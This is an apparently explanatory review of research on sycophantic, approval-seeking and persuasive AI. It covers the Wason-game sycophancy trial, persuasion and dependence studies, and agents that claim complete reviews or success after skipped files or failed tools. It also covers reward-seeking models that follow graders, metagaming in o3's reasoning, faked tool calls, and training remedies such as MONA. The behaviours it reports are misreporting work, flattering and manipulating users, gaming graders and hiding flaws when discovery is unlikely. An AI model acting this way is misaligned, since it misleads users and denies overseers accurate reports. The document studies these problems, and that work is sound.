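A chatbot that sides with someone in a quarrel mostly offers an opinion, but a chatbot can also supply new evidence and choose it to suit the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this second case in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They recruited 557 people to play a version of a game that the psychologist P. C. Wason devised in 1960, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran the game.

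Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The chatbot then presented another sequence, and the participant guessed and rated again, for three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out.

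| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule three and a half times as often as people who saw confirming ones, and five times as often as people who played with the ordinary chatbot. They also lost most of their confidence, which was appropriate because their first guesses were usually wrong. People who saw confirming sequences became more confident, including those who never found the rule.

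Every confirming sequence also obeyed the true rule, so nobody received false information. But the sequences could still mislead a participant who thought the chatbot picked them at random, when in fact it picked them after hearing her guess. If the rule were only "even numbers", few random sequences would go up by exactly two, so seeing several of them would be a good reason to believe the narrower rule.

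Batista and Griffiths prove a general result about a user who picks a hypothesis with the probability she gives it and a chatbot that then produces data as though that hypothesis were true. If she updates by Bayes' rule as though the data were independent of what she said, the probability of each hypothesis stays exactly the same when averaged over users and possible data. Suppose 100 users each start out giving the correct rule a 30% chance. After enough examples that separate the rules, about 30 of them will be certain of the correct rule and about 70 certain of a wrong one. Everyone has become confident, but the average probability they give the correct rule is still about 30%. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users ended up in much the same position when the chatbot invented all its evidence.

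The experimental evidence is weaker for some of the comparisons. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences wasn't statistically significant, and the ordinary chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test. The game was also short and had no stakes, whereas people bring firm prior opinions to politics or their own health.

In another condition, Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to validate users' thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but gave it no instructions about sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, a higher share than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples was evidently enough to mislead people without praise.

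The ordinary chatbot may have chosen confirming examples because training had rewarded agreement, but Batista and Griffiths list other possible reasons. A model could treat a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, or continue the conversation in the way most consistent with the guess. They didn't ask participants to rate the chatbot, so the nearest measure of approval is how many people stayed to the end. Among people who saw random sequences, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. A developer who counted completed conversations as successes would therefore have preferred the confirming chatbot, even though it taught people less.

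### Persuasion on request

A chatbot can also move people toward views they don't already hold. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

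The models shifted opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. Ordinary members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition by 8.3. After some of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they reached 9.7 points. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

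The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. A group's average number of claims predicted its persuasiveness better than its number of accurate claims did.

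These trials show that chatbots can persuade people, but not that training on approval would lead them to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the position and told the model to argue for it using a particular technique. Training on ratings would reinforce persuasive replies only if persuaded users gave higher ratings. The beliefs that raise ratings would also usually differ from those in the trials. A user has little reason to reward a chatbot for changing her mind about national policy, but she may well reward one that convinces her that its answer is correct or her booking went through. Such beliefs are probably easier to instil, because she would like them to be true. A developer can also easily find an instruction to persuade, but might detect a habit learned from ratings only through its effects.

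When the models had to write short, slow messages, participants rated their arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, both by about 12 points out of 100, and they enjoyed the conversation less. The more persuasive version was therefore also the more popular one, though people may have liked it for giving them more information rather than for changing their minds. But the feeling of having learned a lot was as closely linked to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Training a system on those ratings would therefore do little to discourage false claims.

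In a final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model raised donations by 21 pence over the control conversation, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by 7 pence. This is one of the few experiments in the field to measure what people did rather than what they intended to do.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations. A system gains from changing a user only while the change lasts, so fading weakens the incentive to change people for later rewards. Regular conversations might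 sustain the effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Delusions and other real conversations

Some users have talked with chatbots for hours or days and come to believe that they have made a great discovery, or come to hold stranger beliefs. News reports and lawsuits have linked such conversations to delusions, self-harm and suicide. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used records of real conversations and described chatbots dismissing counter-evidence, so at least some chatbots behave in ways that could sustain a delusion.

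Researchers can't tell from logs how often this happens, or whether the person would have become deluded anyway. Someone entering a psychotic episode may seek out a chatbot because it is always available and never objects, in which case heavy use is partly a symptom. An experiment that could settle this would be unethical. The experiments with healthy volunteers make it plausible that the chatbot contributes, but gaining a few points of confidence about a number game is very different from becoming deluded. Batista and Griffiths note that their participants did not lose touch with reality.

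Users also shape the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of tens of thousands of conversations, which found that sycophancy was most common when people asked for relationship advice and that users sometimes push the model toward validating them. In a long log it can be hard to tell whether the chatbot led the user or the user steered the chatbot into saying what she wanted. This makes little difference to approval, because a user who returns every night for hours counts as highly engaged regardless of how the conversations affect her.

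Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that models could also persuade people to believe such theories.

### Several weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues studied the effects of repeated conversations on 1,364 American adults over three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The suggested topics involved something unwise the user had done or was considering, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the trial probably overstates how much agreement matters in everyday use.

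The researchers had chosen four main outcomes in advance. The agreeing and neutral groups didn't differ significantly in how understood they felt by others, how intellectually humble they were, or whether they rated themselves above the average person. The fourth outcome was whether people would rather take a personal problem to their chatbot or to friends and family. They still leaned slightly toward friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the agreeing group.

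That group was also a little less satisfied with its social life (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though its members spent no less time with other people. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. None of the main effects was concentrated among people with few friends, agreeable personalities or prior trust in AI advice.

Here the change in users did accompany higher approval. People consistently found the agreeing chatbot more helpful and more understanding than the others, and felt better after talking to it. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the shift in where they would go for advice. This sort of analysis can't prove that feeling understood came first, because people who had already come to prefer the chatbot might describe it as understanding. In another of the team's experiments, 500 people had a short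 conversation with each of the three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the agreeing one. They picked it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, and they didn't think its advice more useful than people who chose another version did.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI looked for signs of dependence by asking 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices. People who used it for longer ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the longer use. The trial also had no group without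 a chatbot, so the average changes over the four weeks could reflect the season.

Participants randomly assigned to an expressive, emotionally responsive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned to text. Yet at equal amounts of use, the voice users were less dependent than the text users, which doesn't fit a simple story in which a more engaging chatbot makes people more dependent. This comparison needs care because the voice itself led people to talk for longer. If longer use causes dependence, an analysis that holds time constant leaves out part of the harm the voice did. The advantages of voice also shrank or disappeared at high levels of use.

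### Looking for preference shifts

Most of this evidence is about beliefs, such as whether a rule is correct, who was right in a quarrel, or whether a policy is a good idea. Much less of it is about what people want. The shift in where people would go for advice may be a change in what they want, and it would benefit a system scored on engagement. But it could also be a change of belief. People may have learned that a chatbot is pleasant and always available, and still want what they wanted before. The shift appeared early in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues and then persisted, which fits this explanation better than a slow change in taste.

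Lower satisfaction with the same amount of social life is more suggestive, since it could mean that people had begun to expect more of their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. In another of their experiments, people who had just talked with the agreeing chatbot expected that getting a friend or relative to understand the same problem would take more effort. However, three weeks of using the chatbot didn't make people feel less understood by others.

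The strongest evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which reports randomised trials with 3,534 people. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and followed some users for four weeks. They distinguished how pleasant people found the conversations (*liking*) from how much they desired more of them (*wanting*). Psychologists treat a growing gap between the two as a sign of dependence. With the relationship-seeking models, liking started high and declined, while attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship increased. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve users' psychological or social health.

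Whether that change raised approval depends on how one measures it. A developer who asked users to rate each conversation would have seen the relationship-seeking model's scores fall over time, but return visits might have risen if people acted on their intentions. The model's appeal and users' attachment to it were both greatest at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, so training on either would probably stop short of the most extreme behaviour. Because the researchers set the model's behaviour themselves, the trials can't show that any system has learned it from feedback.

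The assistant in the warehouse example could gain by lowering the director's standards. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues offers a rough check on whether merely using a chatbot has the same effect, because each chatbot had fixed instructions and no memory of earlier conversations. If users were becoming easier to please, their ratings should have risen from week to week. Ratings for feeling understood rose, and rose faster with the agreeing chatbot, but the other ratings stayed flat or slipped. So there is little sign that users' standards fell over the three weeks. But none of these chatbots was trying to lower them, and a system that tried for months might have more success.

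A better test would measure people's preferences without involving the chatbot. Researchers could ask people to grade a fixed set of answers, some honest and critical, others flattering and flawed, before and after several months of using either an agreeing or a neutral assistant. Graders would get the relevant facts each time, so that differences in beliefs couldn't explain differences in grades. If people who used the agreeing assistant came to prefer the flattering answers despite knowing their flaws, their preferences would have shifted in a way that wins such an assistant higher ratings.

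## How would a system that values the outcome behave differently?

Ordinary use may not reveal what a trained system aims at, because approval-seeking and outcome-valuing systems often behave the same way. In the warehouse example, either kind would correct the budget if it could find the true figures. The two behave differently only when the director's approval and the charity's interests conflict.

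### Five situations

Suppose both systems know the same facts and have the same skills. "Approval" here means the mark the director gives when she reads a report. In the last two rows, it also includes her marks on later reports.

| Situation | Approval-seeking system | Outcome-valuing system |
|---|---|---|
| The director is pleased because she wrongly believes the grant renews | Leaves her pleased | Tells her the grant ends after a year |
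| Only the assistant knows of a flaw in its budget | Admits it only if she is likely to find it anyway | Admits it, above all if she is unlikely to find it |
| The summary has room for three true facts | Picks the three that raise the mark most | Picks the three that most improve her decision |
| It could teach her to check budgets, which would lower its marks for flawed ones | Teaches her only if nearly all its budgets are sound | Teaches her if better decisions are worth the time |
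| It could make her care less about flaws | Does so if enough later marks depend on it | Leaves her standards alone, unless it thinks they harm the charity |

In the first row, the approval-seeking assistant says nothing about the grant because, under the marks used earlier, agreement earns 10 and an admitted flaw earns 4. The outcome-valuing assistant speaks up because she is about to sign a lease. It might ignore a mistake that affects nothing, such as a wrong founding date for the charity, so silence about a harmless error isn't evidence of approval-seeking.

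In the second row, suppose that hiding the flaw earns 9.4 if she misses it and 0 if she finds it. If *d* is the chance that she finds it, hiding earns 9.4 × (1 − *d*) on average. The approval-seeking assistant admits the flaw when this is less than the 4 it earns by admitting it, so *d* must be above about 57%. A higher chance of discovery gives the outcome-valuing assistant less reason to admit the flaw. If the lease would cost the charity £50,000 and she might find the flaw in time herself, admitting it saves £50,000 × (1 − *d*) on average, which is largest when she has no chance of finding it. Researchers could therefore vary only the chance of discovery and see whether the assistant becomes more candid as that chance rises.

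Both assistants have to leave things out of a summary. If the director already intends to sign, the low rent can't change her decision, so the outcome-valuing assistant has no reason to mention it, however much she would enjoy reading it. It includes the one-year limit on the grant because that could change her decision. When choosing which checks to run, it would likewise pick a test that separates good work from bad, whereas an approval-seeking assistant would pick the lenient test that doubled approval from 30% to 60%.

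The fourth row depends on how good the assistant is. Suppose the director gives every report 9.4 before she learns to check budgets, and afterwards gives sound reports 10 and flawed ones 4. If a share *s* of the reports is sound, her average mark is then 4 + 6*s*, which exceeds 9.4 only if *s* is above 90%. A very competent approval-seeker would therefore get higher marks from an expert rater. A system that educates its raters might value the outcome, or it might just expect informed raters to mark it higher.

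In the last row, the outcome-valuing assistant doesn't value later marks for their own sake, and a director who stops caring about flaws also stops catching the assistant's mistakes. It might still try to get her to stop worrying about rounding errors, because the worrying wastes her time.

### Approval now, later, or with all the facts

In the table, approval meant the mark the director gives when she reads the report. Other definitions lead to different behaviour. For example, she might instead mark the assistant later, by how the warehouse decision turned out. Using invented marks, we can compare three things the assistant might do about the grant in that case.

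| What the assistant does | Mark now | Mark in a year | Mark if she knew everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the grant ends, so she turns the lease down | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Leaves it out, and she signs | 9.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves it out, she signs, and it spends the year persuading her that such losses are normal | 9.4 | 9.5 | 2 |

An assistant that seeks immediate approval leaves out the grant, and what happens afterwards doesn't affect its choice. One that seeks approval in a year would be honest if it couldn't influence the director before then, because honesty would earn it a 9 instead of a 2. Since it can influence her, it does best by hiding the problem and then changing how she feels about the result, much as Alice's diet assistant could in the example by Carroll and colleagues. Later approval also depends on whether she finds out what the report omitted, and she never would if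 another donor happened to cover the gap.

Only the last reading favours telling her. It comes close to valuing the outcome, because someone with no false beliefs can't be pleased by a success that never happened. The two can still differ. A fully informed director might rate the assistant lower for misleading her even if the warehouse turned out well, so her approval gives the assistant a reason to be honest that the outcome alone doesn't. She might also want something other than what the system's designer intended. No real rater knows everything, so someone has to predict what a fully informed director would approve of, and decide whether to use the preferences she has now or those she would have after a year with the assistant.

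### Honest approval-seekers and well-meaning liars

Suppose a new director distrusts reports that look too good. He gives a report an 8 if the assistant admits a flaw and a 3 if it admits none. An approval-seeking assistant will promptly admit its flaws, and in ordinary use it will look like an honest one. But it may also invent flaws, since those earn an 8 too. An assistant that values the outcome wouldn't invent them, because a false alarm could lead the charity to lose a good building.

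For many purposes, a system that seeks approval would be good enough if its raters valued candour, but it would stay honest only as long as it expected them to reward honesty. A sample of honest conversations doesn't show that it will stay honest, because a system can treat most people well and exploit a few, as the simulated therapist did with the 2% who were gameable.

A system that values the outcome can also be dishonest. Suppose the charity gains £100,000 from the warehouse lease if it finds a new funder next year and loses £300,000 if it doesn't. The assistant puts the chance of finding one at 90%, so it expects the lease to gain 0.9 × £100,000 − 0.1 × £300,000 = £60,000. The director would put the chance at 60% and expect a loss of £60,000, so she would refuse if she knew that the grant ends. An assistant that cares only about the outcome it expects then leaves that fact out of the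 summary, as the approval-seeker does, but to benefit the charity.

If the true chance is 70%, the lease loses £20,000 on average, and the assistant has kept the one person who could have stopped the mistake from doing so. Good intentions don't protect the charity from the assistant's overconfidence. If the assistant had told her about the grant and argued for the 90% figure, she would have had a chance to object.

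People defend some influence of this kind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, mention organ-donor forms, where making donation the default greatly increases registrations because people tend to keep the default. One might call this beneficial manipulation, but they add that critics consider even beneficial cases harmful because the influence overrides people's autonomy or deliberation.

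A system that values the outcome might also flatter the director. If it expects poor marks to get it replaced by a worse assistant, it has a reason to please the director so that it can help the charity later. Its behaviour in the five situations could then look like approval-seeking.

Avoiding manipulation therefore takes more than valuing the right outcome. A commitment to honesty would rule out the misleading summary, if that commitment covers false impressions as well as false statements. But it would not rule out pressure, such as truthfully reminding the director every morning that forty families will go without food if she turns the lease down. The assistant would also need a commitment to her autonomy, which means leaving the decision to her and influencing it only in ways she would accept.

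### What separates manipulation from teaching

A good teacher changes what pupils believe and want, often on purpose, so influence alone doesn't make something manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues identify four criteria that definitions of manipulation draw on.

A system has an *incentive* to influence a person if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, and it isn't strictly necessary either, because a system with random settings could in principle behave manipulatively by chance.

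A system meets the *intent* criterion if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this is not a claim about whether the system has a mind or moral status. One practical check is to change how a person responds and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. The criterion separates a reliable pattern from an accident, but researchers don't agree on how to measure intent.

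*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their account, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she meaningfully agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. The influence can be covert even if every statement is true, as when someone tells a friend about recent plane crashes to keep him from flying.

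*Harm* depends on whether the person would have been better off without the influence. Judging this means deciding what would otherwise have happened to her, and choosing that comparison involves the same value judgements as choosing a baseline for preference shifts.

Covertness is the most disputed of the four. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points to guilt trips, which seem manipulative even though they needn't be hidden and the target often knows what is going on. "Coercion" doesn't describe them well, because a guilt trip leaves all the target's options open. By contrast, Carroll and colleagues note that graphic smoking warnings aren't clearly manipulative, even though they work on emotion and may tell people nothing new.

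Maths teaching is a borderline case. Carroll and colleagues mention reinforcement-learning systems that choose the order of a pupil's exercises, which would be useless if they didn't change what pupils believe. Suppose such a tutor has learned that a pupil gives up after two failures. Before each hard topic, it adds a few easy questions to build her confidence, without telling her why.

If the tutor's reward depends on later test scores, it has an incentive to use easy questions to build pupils' confidence, because confident pupils practise more. A researcher could test for intent by checking whether the tutor drops the easy questions for pupils they don't help. The method is partly covert, since the pupil knows that software picks the questions but not that it is managing her mood. She is probably better off than with the textbook order, unless the easy questions make her so confident that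 she stops revising.

Whether the tutor counts as manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation. Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not, which would include the tutor. A definition that requires harm would probably exclude it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward a hidden objective, which would also exclude the tutor because the pupil knows that the tutor's objective is to teach her maths.

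The tutor could settle much of the question by telling the student what it is doing. If it explains that it starts with easier questions because they help her keep going, and she is happy with that, the method is ordinary teaching. If the method works only while she doesn't know about it, for example because the tutor pretends the easy questions are hard, she has a reason to object.

The case also shows how the two kinds of system can behave alike at first and differently later. Suppose the tutor's reward were the pupil's rating of each lesson. Both kinds of tutor could start with the same easy questions. But a tutor that seeks good ratings would keep setting easy questions for as long as the pupil enjoyed them, while one that values her learning would make them harder even if her ratings fell.

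### Do models volunteer their own errors?

The second situation is the easiest to test on real models, because researchers can compare what a model reports with a record of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 recent models working as *agents*, systems that carry out a task in many steps using software tools. The researchers planted defects in sets of files, such as a software team's backlog, a collection of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. They then asked each agent to review a set and explain how it had scoped its review. The files were short enough for every model to read in full.

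A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

| Outcome | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

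When a review was incomplete, the report misled the reader about it 80.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models in the same family did no better. Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents made complete reviews more common, but reports on incomplete reviews were as unreliable as before or worse.

The honest reports came with the worst reviews, partly because many of them were about the proofs, where defects were hard to spot, but they did warn the reader not to rely on those reviews. A rater who saw only the reports would probably still prefer the confident ones, and Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have penalised disclosure in this way. They note that OpenAI blamed similar false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

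They also give a rival explanation. If training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, training could never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model that learned only to claim completion would have looked fine until it was given a long, tedious task. This could happen even if no rater preferred a false report.

Carelessness is a third possibility. An agent that doesn't check which files it opened might assume it opened them all. Careless agents should sometimes report gaps that don't exist, while approval-seeking ones should err mostly in their own favour. The study can't show whether the errors mostly favoured the agents, because the researchers put every run in which the agent saw all the files into one category, whatever its report claimed. The study's rates also come from only five tasks, which the researchers deliberately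 made demanding, so they don't apply to agents' work in general.

Carelessness is a less plausible explanation in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), because the model saw a message that the necessary tool had failed, for instance that an attachment was missing, before replying to the request. Across six models, 22.8% of replies still claimed an unsupported success. In the three models tested first, such claims were rare when the user asked neutrally, pressed for speed or expected a particular answer. They reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and were also common when the user wanted the failure concealed.

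This looks like pleasing the user, though the tasks differed between conditions, so the wording may not be the cause. When Zhu and colleagues added an instruction not to claim anything unsupported and to disclose the limitation, the rate fell to 9.3%, so the models could often recognise that they lacked the evidence. This doesn't show which kind of system they are, because an approval-seeker would also become more candid when asked to be.

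*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gives a more innocent explanation of such errors. It reports that agents are honest about failures they are told about, and that most invented results follow failures that the agent's input doesn't mention. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest replies about tenfold. These findings are hard to reconcile with the 22.8%, unless user pressure in the other study explains the difference. The explanation may fit the file reviews better, since no message told those agents that they had skipped anything.

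Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, includes a comparison that comes close to varying the chance that a false claim is discovered. Advani examined 9,876 records of agents handling customer-service tasks. When only the agent could act on the system, 44–52% of failures ended with a false claim of success. When a simulated customer could check independently, 3% did.

An approval-seeking system would behave like this, whereas the £50,000 calculation predicts a rise instead of a fall for a system that values the outcome. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and a customer who can see that something is still broken may say so, which gives the agent the information it lacked. Advani says more settings of this kind are needed to isolate the cause.

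Ryan Greenblatt reports a similar pattern from his own experience in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). Models oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. He calls this misalignment "in a mundane behavioral sense", a description that doesn't specify the cause.

None of these studies includes a user who is already satisfied, because the test ends once the agent has written one report. Testing the first situation in the table would require a further step, in which the user thanks the agent for the complete review and the agent either accepts the thanks or corrects her. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues did let satisfied customers keep believing that failed bookings had gone through, but only after training on simulated ratings that rewarded this.

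### Do answers change with what the grader wants?

A direct way to tell the two kinds of system apart is to change what a model believes its rater wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, where the rater is a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's output. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect what it does.

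Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because a model may recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues instead gave the model new beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. They then compared how often each copy did a given thing:

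gap = rate when the grader wants it and leadership doesn't − rate when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's. The documents have to give the grader and the developer conflicting preferences, because otherwise a model that acts to serve its developer might treat the grader's preference as evidence of the developer's. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but did poorly with the model trained to please users.

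They then tested versions of o3 saved during a stage of training that focused on capabilities. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the job only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

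The 9% is a clear case of an honest approval-seeker. That copy had learned that leadership wanted the task finished, so by keeping its promise it went against what it believed its developer wanted. Anyone who saw only its behaviour would have called it trustworthy.

This is better evidence about motivation than a record of bad behaviour, because the researchers changed the models' beliefs and the behaviour then changed too. But the saved versions had no safety training and were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the invented documents described situations much like the test. On other tasks the gap grew less, or the evidence was mixed. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the coding environments they tested, since a model may think about graders there and not in an ordinary chat. And the test can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other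 goal, for example by avoiding retraining.

Models sometimes mention graders in their written reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. Metagaming became more common over one stage of o3's training, and in one environment it rose steadily even though the reasoning didn't get longer. In one example, the instructions told the model not to use code for a calculation. The model noted that it could do so anyway, but that someone might inspect its work and notice. It then obeyed, apparently because it thought it might get caught.

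OpenAI found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour, so metagaming alone doesn't show whether a model will misbehave. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the published transcripts show metagaming at all. Metagaming seems rare in everyday use. Manual checks confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

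Models can also respond to graders without mentioning them. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Some agents also act on what they expect the grader to see. Smyth and colleagues cite a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some of the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

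Improvement is as hard to interpret as misbehaviour. In the environment that tempts models to falsify a log, the late version of o3 misbehaved 95.2% of the time and the released model 0.7%. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or just not to mention the grader. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help to distinguish these explanations. Exposing the released model to documents claiming that the grader rewards falsified logs should make it falsify them again if it had only stopped mentioning the grader, but not if its honesty didn't depend on the grader.

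## Which changes to training reduce the incentive to influence the rater?

If a model is honest only while it predicts that its grader will reward honesty, its developer needs training that does reward it. This is hard because different kinds of influence raise the model's marks at different times. For example, when a charity director grades a model's reports, agreeing with her raises the mark at once. Leaving out the end date of a grant raises it until she finds out, and lowering her standards raises it only on later reports. A change to training that stops one of these from raising marks can leave the others unaffected, or even make one of them more effective.

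The remedies in earlier sections solve only part of the problem. Penalising agreement works only if somebody knows that the user is wrong. The therapy chatbot was still harmful after researchers tried safety data and a filtering judge. Penalising the recommender discourages welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. Other researchers have changed more basic features of training, such as how far into the future rewards count and what the rater knows when she judges.

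### Shorter horizons

A system trained to maximize reward over only one or two steps would have no incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because doing so increased reward only from the third step on. Similarly, an assistant rewarded only for its current report would have no reason to lower the director's standards, but it would still gain by agreeing with her.

Carroll and colleagues warn that a shorter horizon can also create new incentives for influence. Suppose a user rates an infuriating video 12 and an ordinary one 10, but the infuriating video puts her in a bad mood, so she rates the next two videos 5 each instead of 10. A system with a three-step horizon shows her the ordinary video because her ratings then total 30 rather than 22. With a one-step horizon, the system counts only the first rating, so it shows her the infuriating video.

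A system's horizon can also be longer than the developer intended. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. As in Russell's argument, it can improve its score by making its users more predictable, but it can do so without changing anyone's mind. If inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away and the remaining readers are more predictable, its accuracy rises.

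Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead doesn't account for how today's article affects next month's readership, so it isn't trained to drive anyone away. The danger is that engineers who don't know the incentive exists may reveal it by changing something that seems unrelated.

Their main example is population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner may be optimizing only for the next step, but the method compares their results after many steps. A learner that happened to make its users more predictable early on will score well in that comparison, and the method will copy it.

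In one test of whether training leads learners to influence what they later have to predict, learners guessed two numbers that vary randomly around zero. The best guess for both is zero, but a guess above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other in the next round. That guess adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error later, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance exceeds 0.25. Learners given ordinary training did not do this, but adding population-based training, which copies the learners that perform best, often led them to. In a simulated news service, adding it also made users' interests shift earlier, faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it shows only how much population-based training added to the change.

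Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so another learner inherits the changes it made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service. The problem may arise in practice with chatbots. If a company trains several versions on single replies, runs them for a month and keeps the one with the most returning users, it is selecting on results over a month.

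### MONA: foresight from an overseer

A system that considers only the next reward will be bad at tasks that need preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way around this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected rewards later

With MONA, it learns to choose the action that maximises

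reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The overseer makes the estimate without seeing the action's results. An assistant can still learn to spend a morning collecting the charity's bank statements, because the overseer can see why that will help. But later marks never count towards an earlier action, so the assistant can't learn to soften the director's standards from the better marks that follow.

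Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed only those. With MONA, it earned less total reward but wrote programs that did better on tests it hadn't written.

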